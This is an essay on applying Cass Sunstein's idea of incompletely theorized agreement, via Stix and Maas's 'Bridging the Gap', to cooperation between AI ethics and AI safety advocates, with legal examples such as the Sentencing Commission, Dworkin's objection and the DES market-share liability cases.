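# Incompletely theorized agreement as a basis for joint AI policy between ethics and safety advocates

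## The proposal and the two groups it addresses

An incompletely theorized agreement is an agreement on a result among people who do not share the full theory behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the idea in 1995 to explain how judges can join in a ruling while disagreeing about its deepest justification. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied it to artificial intelligence in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Their proposal addresses ethics advocates, the researchers and campaigners who prioritize harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses, and safety advocates, who prioritize the severe or catastrophic risks of more capable AI. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups jointly back concrete policies that serve both, without first settling which risks matter most.

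Two people can support a rule against networks of fake online accounts that post text written by a language model, but for different reasons. One wants to protect next year's election by keeping voters from mistaking the fake accounts for public opinion. The other thinks little about next year. She expects much stronger AI within a few decades, believes that a society will need a shared set of facts to govern it, and supports the rule because fake accounts undermine those shared facts. Cambridge researchers described the danger that worries both of them in *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, where they warned that language models that routinely run fake personas could ruin the information on which democratic self-government depends. The two supporters can draft the rule and lobby for it together while still disagreeing about where the next research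 grant should go.

Stix and Maas define AI policy as "concrete soft or hard governance measures". Legislation is a hard measure, while codes of conduct and statements of principle are soft because nobody can enforce them in court. The definition also covers standards, economic policy and the research agendas behind all of these. Stix and Maas state that they assume policy can improve the development and use of AI. Their definition awkwardly includes principles, the least concrete item on the list, although they want agreement on measures specific enough to act on and warn against settling for phrases about "responsible AI development".

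### The two groups around 2018 to 2021

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the quarrel to the early decades of the field. Pioneers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to reach human-level thinking soon, and by 1965 Good was already wondering whether such a machine would be docile enough for people to control. When the predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and some came to see work on human-level machines as a risk to their respectability. The argument revived in the 2010s, partly because advances in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, brought AI into medical diagnosis and cars. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), with some help from celebrities, also led people to take seriously the idea that a machine far more intelligent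 than people might one day escape their control.

Ethics advocates thought this attention drew focus away from their own concerns. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that worry about superintelligent machines was "hand-wringing" and "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples included software that assessed criminal defendants in the United States and led to harsher sentences for African Americans. Other ethics advocates worked on data privacy, autonomous weapons or accidents with self-driving cars. They could point to specific systems and, often, to people those systems had hurt.

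Safety advocates feared above all that people would build an AI of superhuman ability and fail to control it. By about 2018, many were also concerned about how very advanced AI might affect international security and the distribution of power. Baum traces this priority to the moral view that all lives count equally, including future ones. There may be vastly more future people than people alive now, so on this view even a small chance of a catastrophe that ends or permanently damages civilization outweighs most present problems. He notes the irony that the principle of equality behind opposition to racial bias also leads some people to give racial bias a low priority.

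The groups worked on different things, and Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, also reported open hostility between them. One side called the other's concerns overblown, and some on the other side held that their own problems dwarfed anything AI was doing at present. Some of the scorn came from people who were not ethics advocates. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Baum's "presentist" faction, the people who wanted attention on existing AI, included many computer scientists with little interest in social harm of any kind. Baum therefore wanted to group together everyone who cared about AI's effects on society, including both ethics and safety advocates, and separate them from researchers who pursued AI for its own sake.

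### Near-term against long-term

The distinction that did catch on was between near-term and long-term concerns, since ethics advocates worked on problems that had already arrived and safety advocates on problems that had not. The usual definitions mixed time with capability. An often-cited 2017 guide by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced.

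Prunkl and Whittlestone separated the labels into four dimensions. A researcher may care about present systems or much more advanced ones; immediate effects or distant ones; well-understood problems or speculative ones; and harms of any size or only the very largest. Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a position on one does not determine a position on the others. If a present-day lending algorithm shuts poor families out of credit and the resulting inequality lasts for generations, the capability is near-term but the impact is long-term. Researchers who sort themselves by the labels may each leave such a case to somebody else. Prunkl and Whittlestone also sketched where institutions stood, placing the AI Now Institute in New York firmly with present systems and immediate effects. In their sketch, the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford mostly studied the long-run effects of systems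 at every level of capability, and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge covered a still wider range.

Misleading labels also led to poor arguments. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligent AI was no threat, citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never depended on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now, and that the picture of two camps helped to hide this.

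Stix and Maas took up the criticism. They kept the labels but called the split "fuzzy", and warned that a merely perceived distinction "may eventually become a self-fulfilling prophecy", even when it rests on misunderstanding or simplified popular science accounts. They do not explain how this would happen. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) repeat the warning in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* and supply a plausible mechanism from research on political conflict. Once people sort themselves into two sets of opinions, fewer hold the mixed views that let someone vouch for one side to the other.

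Later evidence shows separation between the two groups more clearly than hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, roughly half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it joined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 32 papers were classed as radical confrontation, fewer than the 59 that tried to connect the fields critically. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but on their scales a technical paper on fairness in hiring scores as disengaged simply because it never mentions safety, which its author may have had no reason to do. The 95.4% figure also cannot show whether the labels caused the separation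 or only described it.

### The paper and its argument

Stix and Maas, who worked in different parts of the field, published *Bridging the Gap* in the journal *AI and Ethics* in January 2021. Stix was a doctoral candidate at Eindhoven University of Technology and, during the writing, coordinated the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside experts that advised the European Commission. Maas wrote most of his share on a doctoral grant from the University of Copenhagen. By the final edits he was a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to the survival of humanity.

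Stix and Maas were answering a call from Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), made in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and held that the appearance of disconnection was a mistake. They argued that people with long-term concerns should attend to present issues because today's research directions and policies could shape later outcomes, while people with near-term concerns could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Baum had made a similar appeal a year earlier, listing activities on which the two sides' interests already coincided. Neither piece gave much guidance for cases where the two sides support the same policy for conflicting reasons, and Stix and Maas tried to fill that gap.

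Several of the people who made these appeals worked at institutes with a long-term focus: Baum at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Prunkl at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Maas, by the end, at the Cambridge centre. Ethics advocates may therefore not have been equally eager, though these affiliations do not weaken the argument.

Stix and Maas start from the assumption that experts influence policy much more as a united front than as scattered subgroups, and they support it with episodes from nanotechnology, genetic engineering and missile defence. They want policymakers to see an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts with shared knowledge and policy goals to whom officials turn for advice. Experts who quarrel in public and treat policymakers' attention to one side as a loss to the other risk looking like rival interest groups. Stix and Maas thought the matter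 urgent because AI policy was still young in 2021. Officials had not yet settled on a way of framing the problems, and Stix and Maas expected the framings to become difficult to change.

Stix and Maas also claim that the disagreements are smaller than they look. A safety advocate might neglect present harms, believing they have no lasting effects. Stix and Maas reply that surveillance, job automation and military uses of AI will probably grow more disruptive as the technology improves, and that a society already in turmoil will cope worse with later problems. Another concern is that AI, or the law around it, may change so much that measures written now will be useless. They answer that few people hold this view deeply and that policy work may stay useful longer than skeptics expect.

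This is the least supported part of the case. Stix and Maas offer no survey to show that few people hold the view, and they describe their map of the disagreements as an indicative sketch that interviews or opinion surveys would improve. They also focus on practical differences and say little about moral ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone had named two moral differences, over whether people owe more to those alive today than to those who will live later, and over whether the worst off should come first. People can accept the argument about surveillance growing more disruptive and still disagree on both questions.

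Stix and Maas argue that the two groups can cooperate even where they disagree deeply. They propose an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the groups agree on policies without resolving those disagreements. This approach suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved in time. They suggest norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, measures to protect public debate, and limits on technologies that let the powerful steer what citizens see and think. They expect both groups to want action in each area, each for its own reasons.

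Stix and Maas did not propose that the groups merge or ignore their differences. They expected some policy projects to matter to only one group, and thought variety was generally healthy for a scientific community. They also took no position on whether today's algorithmic harms are more urgent than later risks, or on how plausible scenarios involving very advanced AI are. An ethics advocate who thinks those scenarios are far-fetched and a safety advocate who thinks present harms are comparatively minor can therefore both accept the proposal without changing their views.

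### From near-term and long-term to ethics and safety

The older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", have since given way to "AI ethics" and "AI safety", though "ethics" and "safety" were each once used for both sides. *Near-term AI ethics*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, pairs the term with "long-term AI ethics". People also spoke of short-term and long-term safety, according to *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a 2026 blog post by a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute. He objects that this vocabulary assumed extinction risk was far off, when he thinks AI capable of causing extinction may arrive within a few years. Bristow and colleagues consider both old labels inaccurate, because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and an uncontrolled AI could do serious harm within a decade. The labels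 also carried an insult, since "near-term" could suggest short-sightedness and "long-term" flattered those who applied it to themselves.

The two groups had also come to publish in different places. The two main AI ethics conferences both date from 2018, while safety researchers, who have no peer-reviewed conference solely their own, publish much of their work through their laboratories and as preprints. Newcomers could still miss the division. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms were nearly synonymous until 2022, when he began working on safety at OpenAI and learned that the communities "despise each other". The current names at least describe a subject. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents safety as a problem of control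 and ethics as a problem of justice. Bristow and colleagues object to these names too, because concern for people in the distant future is an ethical position, and bias in a police system is a safety issue for the people it singles out.

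## How incompletely theorized agreements work in law

The judges on an appeal court may disagree about morality as sharply as the public does, but they still have to decide each case together, often quickly, and then work together on the next one. Sunstein (1995) explained in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, that they do this by agreeing on a result and a narrow reason for it, and that their joint opinion goes no deeper. He had already presented this account at Harvard in his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994).

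### From the abstract to the particular

Suppose that five judges must decide whether a city may refuse a permit for a march. One thinks freedom of speech serves democracy and another thinks it protects personal autonomy, and they cannot settle that disagreement in the time they have. So they ask a narrower question, whether a city may refuse a permit because its officials dislike the marchers' message. All five think it may not. This decides the case, and they can all sign an opinion that gives that as the reason, despite their different views of what free speech is for. If they had disagreed here too, they could have asked the still narrower question of whether this refusal resembled one that an earlier court had struck down. On Sunstein's account, judges try to stay at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case, and they become more ambitious only when they have to.

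Legislators can also agree on a law without agreeing on the reasons for it. One may believe that people have duties to other species, another may want to keep ecosystems stable, and a third may hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. All three can vote to protect endangered species while keeping their own views about why nature matters.

By Sunstein's standard, almost everything people believe about law and morals is incompletely theorized. To theorize a subject completely, a person would need both a general theory and every step that leads from it to a concrete conclusion, and few people have both. People know that dropped objects fall and that snow melts without knowing exactly why, and someone can likewise know that slavery is wrong without being able to give the ultimate justification. The phrase therefore covers one person who is unsure of her own foundations as well as a group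 whose members are each sure of different ones. Stix and Maas are concerned with the group.

The observation is much older than the term. Sunstein opened his lectures with a passage by John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, who thought happiness too complex and indefinite for people to pursue directly. They pursue secondary ends instead, and Mill noticed that thinkers who disagreed widely about the ultimate standard agreed about these ends much more than one would expect. Sunstein extended this remark about moral philosophers to institutions. He meant it largely as a description of English and American law, and as a challenge to scholars who believe that a whole area of law, such as the law of accidents, expresses a single theory. He also thought the practice was good, partly because judges lack time and owe respect to one another's deepest commitments.

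### Three kinds of agreement

People can leave a theory incomplete at different points. The most familiar case is agreement on a general principle without agreement on how it applies. Nearly everyone thinks that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Similarly, people who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Sunstein calls such agreements incompletely specified, and points out that the people who later decide what they mean are often not the people who made them. Constitutions depend on such agreements. Sunstein (2000) noted in *Constitutional Agreements Without Constitutional Theories* that drafters can all accept freedom of speech or equality under the law and leave later courts to decide what those principles require. The Eastern European constitutions of the early 1990s contained many such clauses, and sharp disputes over their meaning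 soon followed.

Legislatures do much the same when they create regulatory agencies and ask them for "reasonable" or "feasible" rules. The American workplace safety law of 1970 told the government to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". Legislators who would have disagreed about how much an employer should spend to save a life could vote for that phrase. This left the question to the agency and the courts. The Supreme Court did not settle it until 1981, when it decided that "feasible" did not require the agency to weigh costs against benefits.

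People can agree on a mid-level principle while disagreeing about both the theory behind it and how it applies to particular cases. They may accept that government must not discriminate by race without sharing a larger theory of equality or agreeing on whether prison officials may separate inmates by race when tensions are severe. Sunstein's other example is the American doctrine that government may restrict speech only when it presents a clear and present danger. Lawyers disagree about whether this doctrine rests on the good consequences of free speech or on the rights of the speaker, and about whether it protects a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan.

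Sunstein was most interested in agreement on particular outcomes, meaning who wins and who loses, and on the low-level rules that account for them. Two people may agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that Jones broke it, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. They may also agree that an applicant for a disability pension meets the legal definition of disability without having a view on what different disabled people deserve.

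Stix and Maas take this last kind of agreement as their model, and the phrases about responsible AI that they warn against are mid-level principles. The fit is looser than it may seem, because a judge rules on something that has already happened to particular people, while an AI policy is a rule for events that nobody has seen yet. Advocates who agree on a policy are like people who agree on a speed limit before Jones starts driving. However carefully they draft it, they will still have some work to do in applying it.

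Sunstein concedes that he has no procedure for sorting principles into levels, because "high" and "low" are comparative terms, like "big" and "old". He calls a justification low-level if nobody presents it as following from one particular large theory and it is compatible with one or more such theories. In a dispute over a woman who lost her job when she became pregnant, someone may say, from the lowest level to the highest, that this employer must take her back, that employers may not dismiss women for being pregnant, that the law should not make women bear the cost of having children alone, or that people are owed equal concern. The second statement looks like a detail to a philosopher and like a sweeping principle to the employer's lawyer, so two groups can both report that they have agreed on something concrete and mean different things by "concrete".

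Abstraction also covers two qualities that Sunstein later distinguished in *One Case at a Time* (1999), his book on the American Supreme Court. Depth is how far the stated reasons reach towards foundations, and width is how many other cases the decision settles. A speed limit is wide, since it binds every driver on the road, and very shallow. A court that frees one prisoner on the basis of a full theory of human dignity, and adds that its ruling applies to nobody else, has decided deeply and narrowly. An agreement among people with rival theories has to be shallow but can be wide. This matters for policy, because a law that covered only one company's product would be of little use. But each additional case that a wide rule covers is another in which its supporters' different reasons may lead them to different conclusions.

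### Rules, analogies and the choice of reasons

According to Sunstein, judges have two main ways to decide cases without agreeing on first principles. The first is to follow a rule. People may agree that a rule binds them without agreeing on why rules bind anyone, and they can often agree on what it means even when they agree on little else. They may also have different reasons for agreeing that the rule is good. Where no rule settles the matter, judges can argue by analogy, starting from a case in which their judgment is firm and asking whether the harder case is like it. Both methods are supposed to help a court reach the agreement it needs without seeking agreement on questions where none is possible.

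Agreement on the result does not end the argument, however, because a court also has to publish reasons, and each judge may want to see her own in print. Sunstein raises this in a note, refers to the economics of voting, and goes no further. The difficulty is easy to reconstruct. Three judges agree that a manufacturer must pay for an injury even if it was not careless, a rule that lawyers call strict liability. One judge would most like to justify it by economic efficiency, failing that by a fair distribution of losses, and least of all by the victim's rights. Her colleague ranks distribution first, then rights, then efficiency, and the remaining judge ranks rights first, then efficiency, then distribution. Now let them vote on the reasons two at a time:

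- Efficiency beats distribution by two votes to one.
- Distribution beats rights by two votes to one.
- Rights beats efficiency by two votes to one.

The judges agree unanimously on the verdict, but no explanation of it has a stable majority. Whichever reason they vote on last wins, so the choice of reason depends on who sets the order of the votes. A narrow opinion that mentions none of the three theories avoids this problem. A coalition of campaigners would face the same problem if it tried to write a shared preamble before writing its demands.

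### The Sentencing Commission

Sunstein's most detailed example is the United States Sentencing Commission, which Congress created in 1984 because federal judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. Its seven voting members had the task of writing sentencing guidelines. Sunstein relies on one member's account of how they proceeded. That member was Stephen Breyer, then an appeal judge and later a Supreme Court justice.

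Some people urged the commission to base sentences on what offenders deserved. That would have required ranking crimes by how bad they were, and the commissioners disagreed about the order. Negotiating the ranking might also have driven punishments up. A commissioner who thought a crime was worse than the one just ranked would have insisted on a heavier sentence for it, another would have done the same for the next crime, and sentences would have risen across the board for no good reason.

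Others wanted the commission to set sentences by deterrence, so that each punishment would prevent enough crime to justify its cost. But nobody had evidence on how small differences in punishment affected the amount of crime, so the commission could not have used research to decide whether a certain kind of fraud should get eighteen months or twenty-four. Sunstein also thinks the seven members were very unlikely to accept deterrence as the whole purpose of punishment.

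So the commission adopted no general view of what punishment is for. It started from the typical sentence that judges had given in the past, which removed the extreme sentences at both ends. When it departed from past practice, it gave a limited reason. Breyer later said in a talk that the members could not sit down and work the system out rationally because there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions". He invited his listeners to rank all crimes by how much punishment they merited and then compare lists with their friends.

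The commissioners had found a base that both sides of the argument could accept without thinking it ideal. Someone who believed in desert could see the average as the pooled moral judgment of many judges, and someone who believed in deterrence could see it as a working system that nobody yet knew how to improve.

Sunstein does not claim that the commission's approach was ideal. Agreement does not guarantee quality, and he remarks that the commission may have built in judgments that came from ignorance, confusion or prejudice. His more extreme example is a rule that nobody under twenty may work, which would be unjust and wasteful even if everyone agreed on what it meant. Using past practice as a base is therefore sound only if past practice was not unjust throughout, and an average cannot show whether it was. Averaging cancels out the errors of unusually harsh and unusually lenient judges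 but keeps any error that most judges share.

The commission ran into this problem with white-collar crime. Its published guidelines explained that courts had given probation to too many people guilty of fraud, tax evasion, embezzlement and similar offences, which the commission considered serious. It prescribed at least a short prison term for many of them, reasoning that a definite prospect of prison, even a brief one, would deter people. The commission had declined to adopt deterrence as its theory, but this was consistent, since members could accept the point about fraudsters without extending it to every crime. However, they could not have concluded that fraud was serious from the average of past sentences, which implied the opposite. They needed a standard from outside past practice, and in this instance they happened to share one.

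### Overlapping consensus

The political philosopher John Rawls had recently proposed another way for a divided society to agree. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious and moral doctrines endorse the same political principles, each for reasons found in their own doctrine. A Catholic may support freedom of conscience because forced faith has no value, and a utilitarian may support it because persecution causes misery. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which the parties keep only while neither is strong enough to break it. People in an overlapping consensus believe in the principles and would keep to them even if they came to power.

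Sunstein says that incompletely theorized agreement and Rawls's overlapping consensus are related but "far from the same". Both are meant to secure stability among people whose whole views of life differ. Rawls, as Sunstein reads him, hopes that people who disagree on particulars can agree on abstractions and put that agreement to political use, whereas Sunstein is interested in how people who disagree on abstractions can agree on particulars. He accepts that both happen, but he doubts Rawls's approach on practical grounds, because citizens of real democracies disagree about what is right as well as what is good, and many of them distrust abstractions altogether.

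The contrast is less clean than it sounds, since Rawls and Sunstein both leave out the deepest layer, the religious or philosophical foundation, and expect people to reach the shared layer from different starting points. They differ over how abstract the shared layer is. For Rawls it consists of the basic principles of a constitution, and for Sunstein, in the cases that interest him most, it is a verdict. Shared principles can guide a society through new questions, although people will argue about what the principles imply. A verdict is clearer but settles very little beyond itself. If ethics and safety advocates held an overlapping consensus about AI, they would have common principles to consult whenever a new system appeared. Stix and Maas ask them only to support the same measure, so the next measure will need a new agreement.

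Rawls's distinction between a consensus and a truce also applies to the proposal for joint AI policy. An ethics advocate who backs a rule because she thinks it is right will keep backing it when her side has more influence with the minister, but one who backs it only to keep safety advocates' votes may not.

### Agreements outside the courts

Sunstein thought his account might extend to workplaces, families and democratic politics, and he counts the laws on endangered species and trade unions as political examples. But he thought judges had a special reason for modesty because they lack the democratic authority of elected politicians. Politicians and movements are free to invoke large theories, as the women's and environmental movements did with lasting effect. People outside the courts therefore leave theory aside because doing so helps them, not because their office requires it.

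The best-known case is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. While governments were drafting it, UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture, asked philosophers and other thinkers from many traditions what human rights rested on. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part, reported that when someone expressed surprise that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, they answered that they agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

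The drafters kept to that condition. Brazil's delegation wanted the opening article to say that people are made in the image of God, but withdrew the proposal after other delegates objected. An earlier text described human beings as endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and the drafters removed "by nature" because it too committed them to a philosophy. The final article states that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, without giving a reason.

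In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor quoted Maritain and generalised from him. He imagined civilisations agreeing on norms of conduct while each justified them from its own background. He gave the example of Thai Buddhist reformers who supported democracy and human rights. They reasoned from non-violence and from each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment, without relying on the Western idea of an individual who owns rights. Taylor compared this to Rawls's overlapping consensus. The comparison fits because the agreement was on general norms.

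Taylor expected agreement on norms to come first, but thought it would stay fragile unless the parties went on to learn one another's reasons and see some sense in them. Sunstein regards leaving a colleague's deepest convictions alone as a form of respect. His view suits judges on one court, who already know one another's convictions well and can be tactful about them. People who have never worked together may mistake silence about reasons for agreement about them, and then take a later disagreement for bad faith, so Taylor's view suits them better.

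The Declaration mostly illustrates the kind of incompletely theorized agreement in which people share a general principle and leave its application open. Every state that voted for it accepted a right to life, but some of those states execute people and others do not. Delegates had the most trouble where the text became specific. Saudi Arabia abstained, and its objections included the article protecting the freedom to change religion. The rule a reader might take from Sunstein, that more particular questions are easier to agree on, holds when the dispute is about theory. When the dispute is about what people may do, as it was over religious conversion, an abstract formula keeps the parties together.

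Jennifer Prah Ruger, an American scholar of health policy, applied the idea to medicine in *Health and Social Justice* (2009). Philosophers disagree about what makes health care fair. Some would maximise total health, while others would put the worst off first or leave most of it to free choice. Ruger argued that a society can make policy before settling this dispute, because people who hold different theories can still agree on some goals. She gave priority to preventing premature death and avoidable illness. Few if any serious theories of justice are compatible with indifference to children dying of measles, so a government can vaccinate them on the basis of that agreement. But people who agree about measles will disagree if the government must choose between a costly drug that extends a few lives by months and a programme that slightly improves the health of millions.

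### Dworkin's objection

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher whom Sunstein had named among those who look for a general theory in the law, responded with the 1997 lecture *In Praise of Theory*, published in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. It also addressed Richard Posner, a federal judge who wanted courts to look at practical consequences and leave moral philosophy alone. Dworkin argued that judges cannot avoid theory. In his view, a lawyer who says that the law requires something is claiming that some principle justifies existing legal practice better than the alternatives do. Usually nobody has to state the principle because nobody disputes it. But if a judge finds that the principle behind the rule in front of her conflicts with one she applies elsewhere, she has to reason at a more general level to learn which should give way. Dworkin called this justificatory ascent. He did not expect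 judges to do it every day, but he thought they could not tell in advance which cases would require it.

He was especially critical of analogy. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a judge who says that one case is like another must have relied on some principle to decide which similarities matter. On this view, a judge who draws an analogy is stating a conclusion she has already reached through theory.

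Sunstein had seen part of the problem himself. He wrote that officials might wrongly agree that a ban on same-sex marriage is like a ban on marriage between uncles and nieces, when the differences matter more than the similarities. He also accepted that poor analogies push people towards general theory. He responded directly to Dworkin in the same journal with *From Theory to Practice* (1997), but his 1994 lectures already contain an answer on two points. First, people can know that a conclusion is true without knowing entirely why, so a judge who cannot state her theory may still be right about the case. Second, even if some high-level theory of equality is correct and deserves to win, judges who look for it while deciding cases probably will not find it. If they did, they might fail to put it into practice, because courts are badly equipped to carry out large reforms.

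These replies concern what real judges are good at, while Dworkin's objection concerns what a legal judgment consists of, so both men could be largely right. They differed little on practice. Sunstein lets judges become more theoretical when a case requires it, and Dworkin agrees that most cases do not. They disagree about a judge who has a workable low-level answer but suspects that it conflicts with something else in the law. Sunstein would let her leave the suspicion alone if she can decide the case without pursuing it, whereas Dworkin thinks she owes the losing party an answer to it.

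How much the objection matters for AI policy also depends on whether "theory" means one person's reasoning or a justification the whole group shares. A judge can work out a complete theory on her own and still sign a narrow opinion with colleagues who hold other theories. Dworkin has a strong case against telling judges to reason without theory, but a much weaker one against letting people with different theories act together, which is all Stix and Maas ask for.

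Advocates also have less reason than judges to fear inconsistency. A court that treats two similar litigants differently has wronged one of them, whereas a coalition that campaigns for a rule on surveillance this year and ignores a comparable problem next year may be open to criticism but has not denied anyone equal treatment under the law. Once the rule is in force, however, officials and courts must apply it consistently, and they will ask what its purpose was.

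### A test case

Dworkin began his lecture with the kind of question that American courts had faced. A woman was harmed by a drug that many companies made, and she cannot prove whose pills she took. Can she recover damages from companies that may not have supplied them? The Supreme Court of California answered this question in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell alleged that it had given her cancer many years later. Around 200 companies had made DES, and only five were still defendants. Under the ordinary rule, a person who cannot show who injured her loses.

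Sindell's lawyers compared her case to one the same court had decided in 1948. Two hunters had carelessly fired in a man's direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell whose gun it had come from, and the court held both hunters liable unless one could show that the shot was not his. Sindell, too, was an innocent victim of people who, she said, had all been careless, and she could not identify which of them had hurt her.

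But both hunters had been in court, so one of them was certainly guilty, whereas the company that made the pills her mother took might well have been absent. Whether this difference matters depends on why the hunters had to pay. If they paid because each had wrongly put the man in danger, the drug companies are in the same position. If they paid because the court could be sure the guilty hunter was present, and the innocent one was just unlucky, the analogy fails. The facts of the two cases don't settle which reason is right, as Dworkin would have predicted.

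The court decided, by four votes to three, to adapt the old rule because it did not fit as it stood. Each company would pay a part of the damages equal to its share of the market for DES, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. The majority reasoned that, between an innocent victim and careless companies, the companies should bear the loss, that they could bear it more easily, and that they were best placed to find defects and guard against them. Sunstein observed that people reach the same rule on accidents from efficiency, from distribution and from rights, and the majority used all three kinds of reasoning in one opinion. The dissenters objected that a company might now pay for harm it had not caused.

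California's formula worked without a theory as long as no court had to decide what a company was paying for. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court had to decide. Some DES makers could show that a particular mother had not taken their pills, because the pills looked distinctive or had reached only certain shops. A California court would not have held such a company liable. That is right if each company pays for the harm it probably did, since this one certainly did none to this woman. The New York judges reasoned that each company should pay for the risk it had created for the public as a whole, so they held it liable even if it could prove that the mother had not taken its pills. The courts of Iowa and Illinois rejected market-share liability altogether.

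## When advocates may leave their deeper disagreement unsettled

A court must decide Judith Sindell's case even if its judges disagree about the purpose of damages. But ethics and safety advocates do not have to take a joint position on anything, so Sunstein's reasons for leaving theory incomplete, which he wrote mainly with judges in mind, may not apply to them.

### Judges' reasons and campaigners' reasons

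Judges have to decide cases, but campaigners face similar pressure only when someone else sets a deadline. If a parliamentary committee is due to vote on a bill in March, it will not wait for campaigners to settle their differences, so two groups that want the same clause have a reason to ask for it together. When no vote is coming, they have much less reason to stop arguing.

Respect for precedent is the judge's reason that applies least well to advocates. A judge inherits decisions from predecessors who held many different theories. If she adopted one complete theory, she would have to treat many of those decisions as mistakes, although people have planned their lives around them. An advocate can drop last year's position with only some embarrassment. She faces something like precedent only when she asks a legislature to extend existing law, for example by applying product-safety rules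 to AI. No single theory produced those rules, and she can build on them without adopting one.

Sunstein also argued that narrow rulings do less harm to the losing side, because the court has not declared the losers' whole outlook wrong and they may win the next case. Narrow joint texts protect members of a coalition from each other in a similar way. If a joint text against fake accounts gave as its reason that uncontrolled AI is the greatest danger of the century, the ethics advocates who signed it would have publicly conceded the main dispute. They avoid this if the text gives only the narrow reason. But a narrow text does not protect a group's place on the agenda. A minister may have time for two AI measures a year, and if the joint measure is one of them, the group that cared least about it has given up the most.

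Another of his reasons is that an incomplete theory leaves room for moral views to change. The welfare of AI systems is a possible case in AI policy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 57% of whom agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about. A coalition that wrote a full theory in 2021 of whom AI policy exists to protect would probably have left out AI systems. But campaigners can revise a manifesto much more easily than a court can revise its case law, so openness to moral change matters to them mostly when their words are about to become a statute.

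Lack of time is a better reason, at least just before a deadline. A small campaign group answering a government consultation has no more time for theory than a judge does. The reason is weaker between deadlines, because the two groups have had eight years to discuss foundations since Baum published his appeal for reconciliation in 2018, and have mostly done other work. Lack of time justifies leaving the question open while a particular bill is under discussion, but not permanently.

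Judges can show mutual respect by leaving one another's deepest convictions alone. But an advocate's ranking of present against future harms is harder to treat as private, because it affects which research gets funded and whom regulators protect. An ethics advocate can respect a safety advocate and still think the safety advocate should defend her ranking in public.

Sunstein's remaining reason is that human goods are of several kinds, and a theory that measured them all on one scale would leave something out. This will not persuade a safety advocate who judges every policy by the expected number of lives it saves, including future lives. She may still sign the joint text because she expects signing to save lives, but she will have rejected one of the arguments for leaving the theory incomplete.

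Sunstein thought high-level theories were indispensable to democratic politics outside the courts, and AI policy supports his view. Safety advocates put the distant future on the agenda by arguing at length that future people matter, and campaigners against biased software relied on a general idea of racial equality. If both groups gave only low-level reasons in everything they wrote, the public would hear neither argument.

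He also warned about decisions whose real reasons are not made public. In court, the losing side cannot answer an argument it has not heard. A coalition can create a related problem if its members tell an official that a rule would protect elections. She may support it, then feel deceived when she learns that half of them wanted it to prepare for superhuman AI. Advocates can avoid this and still leave their deeper disagreement unsettled if the joint text covers only the measure and each group publishes its own reasons elsewhere.

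### Stix and Maas's two conditions

Stix and Maas would let a community set a theoretical disagreement aside when it appears relatively intractable and the community's members urgently need to deal with a practical problem they share. They count a disagreement as intractable if no decisive answer is likely in the near term, or if people lack the time and capacity to reason it through. The definition covers both moral and scientific questions, especially those where nobody knows how to get the information that would settle them.

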